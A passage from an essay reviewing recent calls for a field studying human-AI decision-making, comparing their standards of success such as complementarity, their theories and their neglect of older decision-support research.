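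Gonzalez and colleagues suggest dividing attention so that AI watches for routine signals while people investigate the unusual ones. They recognise the danger Bainbridge described, that people may stop watching when a machine watches for them. The human-AI team also needs rules about who can overrule whom and when a case should go to someone more senior. In their bank example, an AI scores loan applications, while loan officers decide the borderline cases and explain the decisions to applicants.

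This approach raises questions that an experiment with a single crowdworker can't answer, such as whether a nurse who sees an alert will pass it on. The evidence for its recommendations is weaker, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of it comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. They also write that clinical teams outperform people or AI alone when clinicians have learned to question the AI and the AI gives evidence for its answers. Judging by its title, though, the study they cite is an experiment on how patients evaluate medical consultations.

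They also identify classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty as the "sweet spot" for people working with AI. This is hard to reconcile with a meta-analysis they cite, by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people and AI together did worse on decision tasks, on average, than the better of the two alone. The framework is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as a guide to what works. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) similarly call it "high-level and programmatic" in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*.

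Turchi and colleagues widen the subject further in their framework for closing the "synergy gap", the shortfall between what people and AI achieve together and what they could achieve. They ask designers to consider six elements:

- the social and organisational setting
- assumptions about how people make decisions
- the people taking part
- what the AI can do
- how people and the AI interact
- how to evaluate the result

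The setting matters because residents and planners may disagree about what makes a good city, while weather forecasters broadly agree on how to judge a forecast. A system that recommends one plan as the best could hide that disagreement. Turchi and colleagues also want evaluations to examine whether people keep their skills and autonomy, and whether they can later explain how they reached a decision.

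They present the framework as a shared vocabulary, and it works as a checklist of things a designer might forget. But it doesn't rank the six elements or predict how changing one would affect the result, so if a hospital's system failed, its designers could attribute the failure to any of the six.

### Where the calls differ

The calls differ in what they study, how they define success, which theory they use and who they expect to do the work:

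| Call | Unit studied | Standard of success | Unifying theory | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | A person's decision with a model | Better decisions, with attention to speed, satisfaction and fairness | Common frameworks that researchers still have to develop | Researchers in AI and human-computer interaction |
| Steyvers and Kumar | A person and her beliefs about the AI | Complementarity | Cognitive modelling | Psychologists and computer scientists |
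| Hullman and colleagues | A defined decision problem | The best score possible with the available information | Statistical decision theory | Anyone who runs experiments on decisions |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | A team of people and AI systems | Complementarity, with people accountable | Collective intelligence | Cognitive scientists, AI developers, human factors experts and ethicists |
| Turchi and colleagues | A decision in its social setting | Good outcomes and a good process | No single theory | Designers, experts in the domain and affected communities |

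Many of these different approaches are compatible. Suppose a radiologist accepts a model's wrong reading of a scan. A psychologist could investigate what she believed about the model, and a decision theorist could work out whether she had enough information to reject its reading. Someone studying the team could ask why no colleague checked the scan. All three explanations of the error might be correct.

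The standards of success can conflict, though. If a model is right 95% of the time and the radiologist has no information that it lacks, she can do no better than copy its answers. Doing so uses the model perfectly by the standard of decision theory, but there is no complementarity, because the model would have done equally well without her.

### Complementarity as evidence

Ferrario and colleagues think researchers shouldn't judge people and AI by complementarity alone. One of their objections is that it only compares the pair with its members. With invented figures, two clinics might have these rates of correct diagnoses:

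| | Doctors alone | Model alone | Doctors with the model | Complementarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 55% | 56% | 58% | Yes |
| Clinic B | 80% | 97% | 97% | No |

Clinic A achieves complementarity, but any patient would rather go to clinic B. The measure also leaves out the resources used. If the extra two percentage points at clinic A required every doctor to spend twice as long on each case, the clinic might do more good by seeing more patients. Results can also improve overall while getting worse for one group of patients. And since nobody can calculate complementarity until the outcomes are known, a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the model about the patient in front of her.

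Ferrario and colleagues instead treat complementarity as evidence of reliability. They start from computational reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in accepting a computation's result if the process that produced it is reliable for that task. They apply the theory to a person and a model working together under fixed rules. If a doctor and a model have often done better together than either would have alone, that record gives a patient or a regulator some reason to accept their next diagnosis.

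Other evidence counts too, including whether the model predicts the right thing and has been tested on similar patients. It also matters whether the hospital trains its doctors, monitors errors and tells staff when the model changes. Ferrario and colleagues regard complementarity as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always followed a model that never made mistakes would be reliable, even though nobody could improve on the model. They recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", meaning gains that don't require too much time, attention or training.

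They are right that complementarity is a poor goal on its own, but it also seems weak as evidence for the purpose they give it. A patient at clinic B has good reason to accept a diagnosis because the doctors and the model together are right 97% of the time, even though the model would have done as well alone. Complementarity matters more to the clinic's managers, who have to decide whether to pay for both.

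### Whether the subject needs its own field

Supporters of a new field argue that research on the same question is spread across many places and that the results don't build on one another. Lai and colleagues make this argument most directly. The older research was scattered too, and anyone who wanted to learn from it in 1990 would have had to read about surgery, meteorology, marketing, aviation and clinical psychology. A common field could give researchers one place to compare results and agree on methods.

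The opposing case is that researchers in older fields have already asked the questions and answered many of them. Nobody making these calls argues outright that the older fields are enough, but some of what they write supports that view. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to apply a decades-old theory. Gonzalez and colleagues write that "well-established human factors results apply" to trust in AI, such as the finding that trust depends on a system's reliability and on the user's training and experience.

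Steyvers and Kumar discuss the older research on decision aids and automation and accept that researchers can learn from it, but they argue that AI is different because it can report its confidence, explain its answers and adapt to its user. The first two abilities aren't new, as the Weather Service's rain probabilities and MYCIN's explanations showed. The ability to adapt is a better reason for new research, since neither system could detect that a forecaster or doctor was tired.

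The reference lists of three of the calls show how little they draw on research from the 1970s and 1980s:

| Call | References | From the 1970s or 1980s | Of those, about people deciding with a model or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 2021 version | 156 | 3 | 0 |
| Steyvers and Kumar | About 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Turchi and colleagues | About 40 | 1 | 0 |

Lai and colleagues' three older references cover a method for checking a test's content, a technique for simulating a computer system, and data on prisoners in North Carolina. They also cite a 1955 paper on psychological tests that Meehl co-wrote, but not his 1954 book on prediction. Steyvers and Kumar's one older reference is the study of baseball awards by Arkes and colleagues. Turchi and colleagues cite a 1988 chapter on theories of decision-making. None of the three papers cites the Leeds trials, the research on western weather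 forecasters, or Scott Morton's work on decision support.

Turchi and colleagues trace the subject to an earlier source, the computer scientist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis". A 2026 review, *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, also starts with Licklider and mentions decision support systems only in passing. This history leaves out most of the experiments between Licklider's vision of people and computers working together and modern AI.

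The counts exaggerate the neglect somewhat. Lai and colleagues surveyed studies from 2018 to 2021, so their references were bound to be mostly recent. Older ideas can also reach researchers through later work. Lai and colleagues cite Lee and See's 2004 paper on trust in automation, as do Steyvers and Kumar, who also cite Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper and a 2006 review of advice-taking. But these sources on automation and advice are unlikely to lead a reader to the abdominal pain trials or the MAN/MOS programme.

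The omission matters because the calls are for the kind of research that those programmes attempted. Lai and colleagues want studies of people using a system repeatedly in their own surroundings. The Leeds program's developers studied hundreds of doctors, and the Weather Service followed forecasters for several seasons. Their studies had serious flaws, but these are useful too. For example, anyone testing an AI in a hospital today could learn from the Leeds trials to separate the effect of a structured form from that of the computed diagnosis.

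The case for shared methods and closer contact between researchers is therefore stronger than the case that the subject is new. A new field could provide both, but if its researchers read only work published since 2018, they will probably repeat some of the older fields' mistakes.

### Institutes, workshops and shared data

Some institutions for such a field already exist. The US National Science Foundation and its AI Institute for Societal Decision Making funded Gonzalez and colleagues' work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*. The European Union funds TANGO, the project behind Turchi and colleagues' framework. That framework grew out of the SYNERGY workshops, which began in 2024 and met again in Pisa in 2025 as part of the fourth edition of a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence.

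Researchers from older fields have helped build these institutions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) set out research needs for a US Air Force laboratory. Its committee included John Lee, co-author of the 2004 paper on trust in automation, and Cleotilde Gonzalez, who later led the work on teams. Two other members, Erin Chiou and Nancy Cooke, belong to Arizona State University's Center for Human, Artificial Intelligence, and Robot Teaming. With Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, they have examined what role people should play in fast, high-stakes decisions when an AI's reasoning is hard to understand.

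Shared data has been slower to develop. Lai and colleagues put the papers from their survey online and asked for new datasets designed around the decisions that researchers want to understand. In 2026, Gonzalez and colleagues were still calling for shared benchmarks that would measure how well people and AI work together, in addition to their accuracy.
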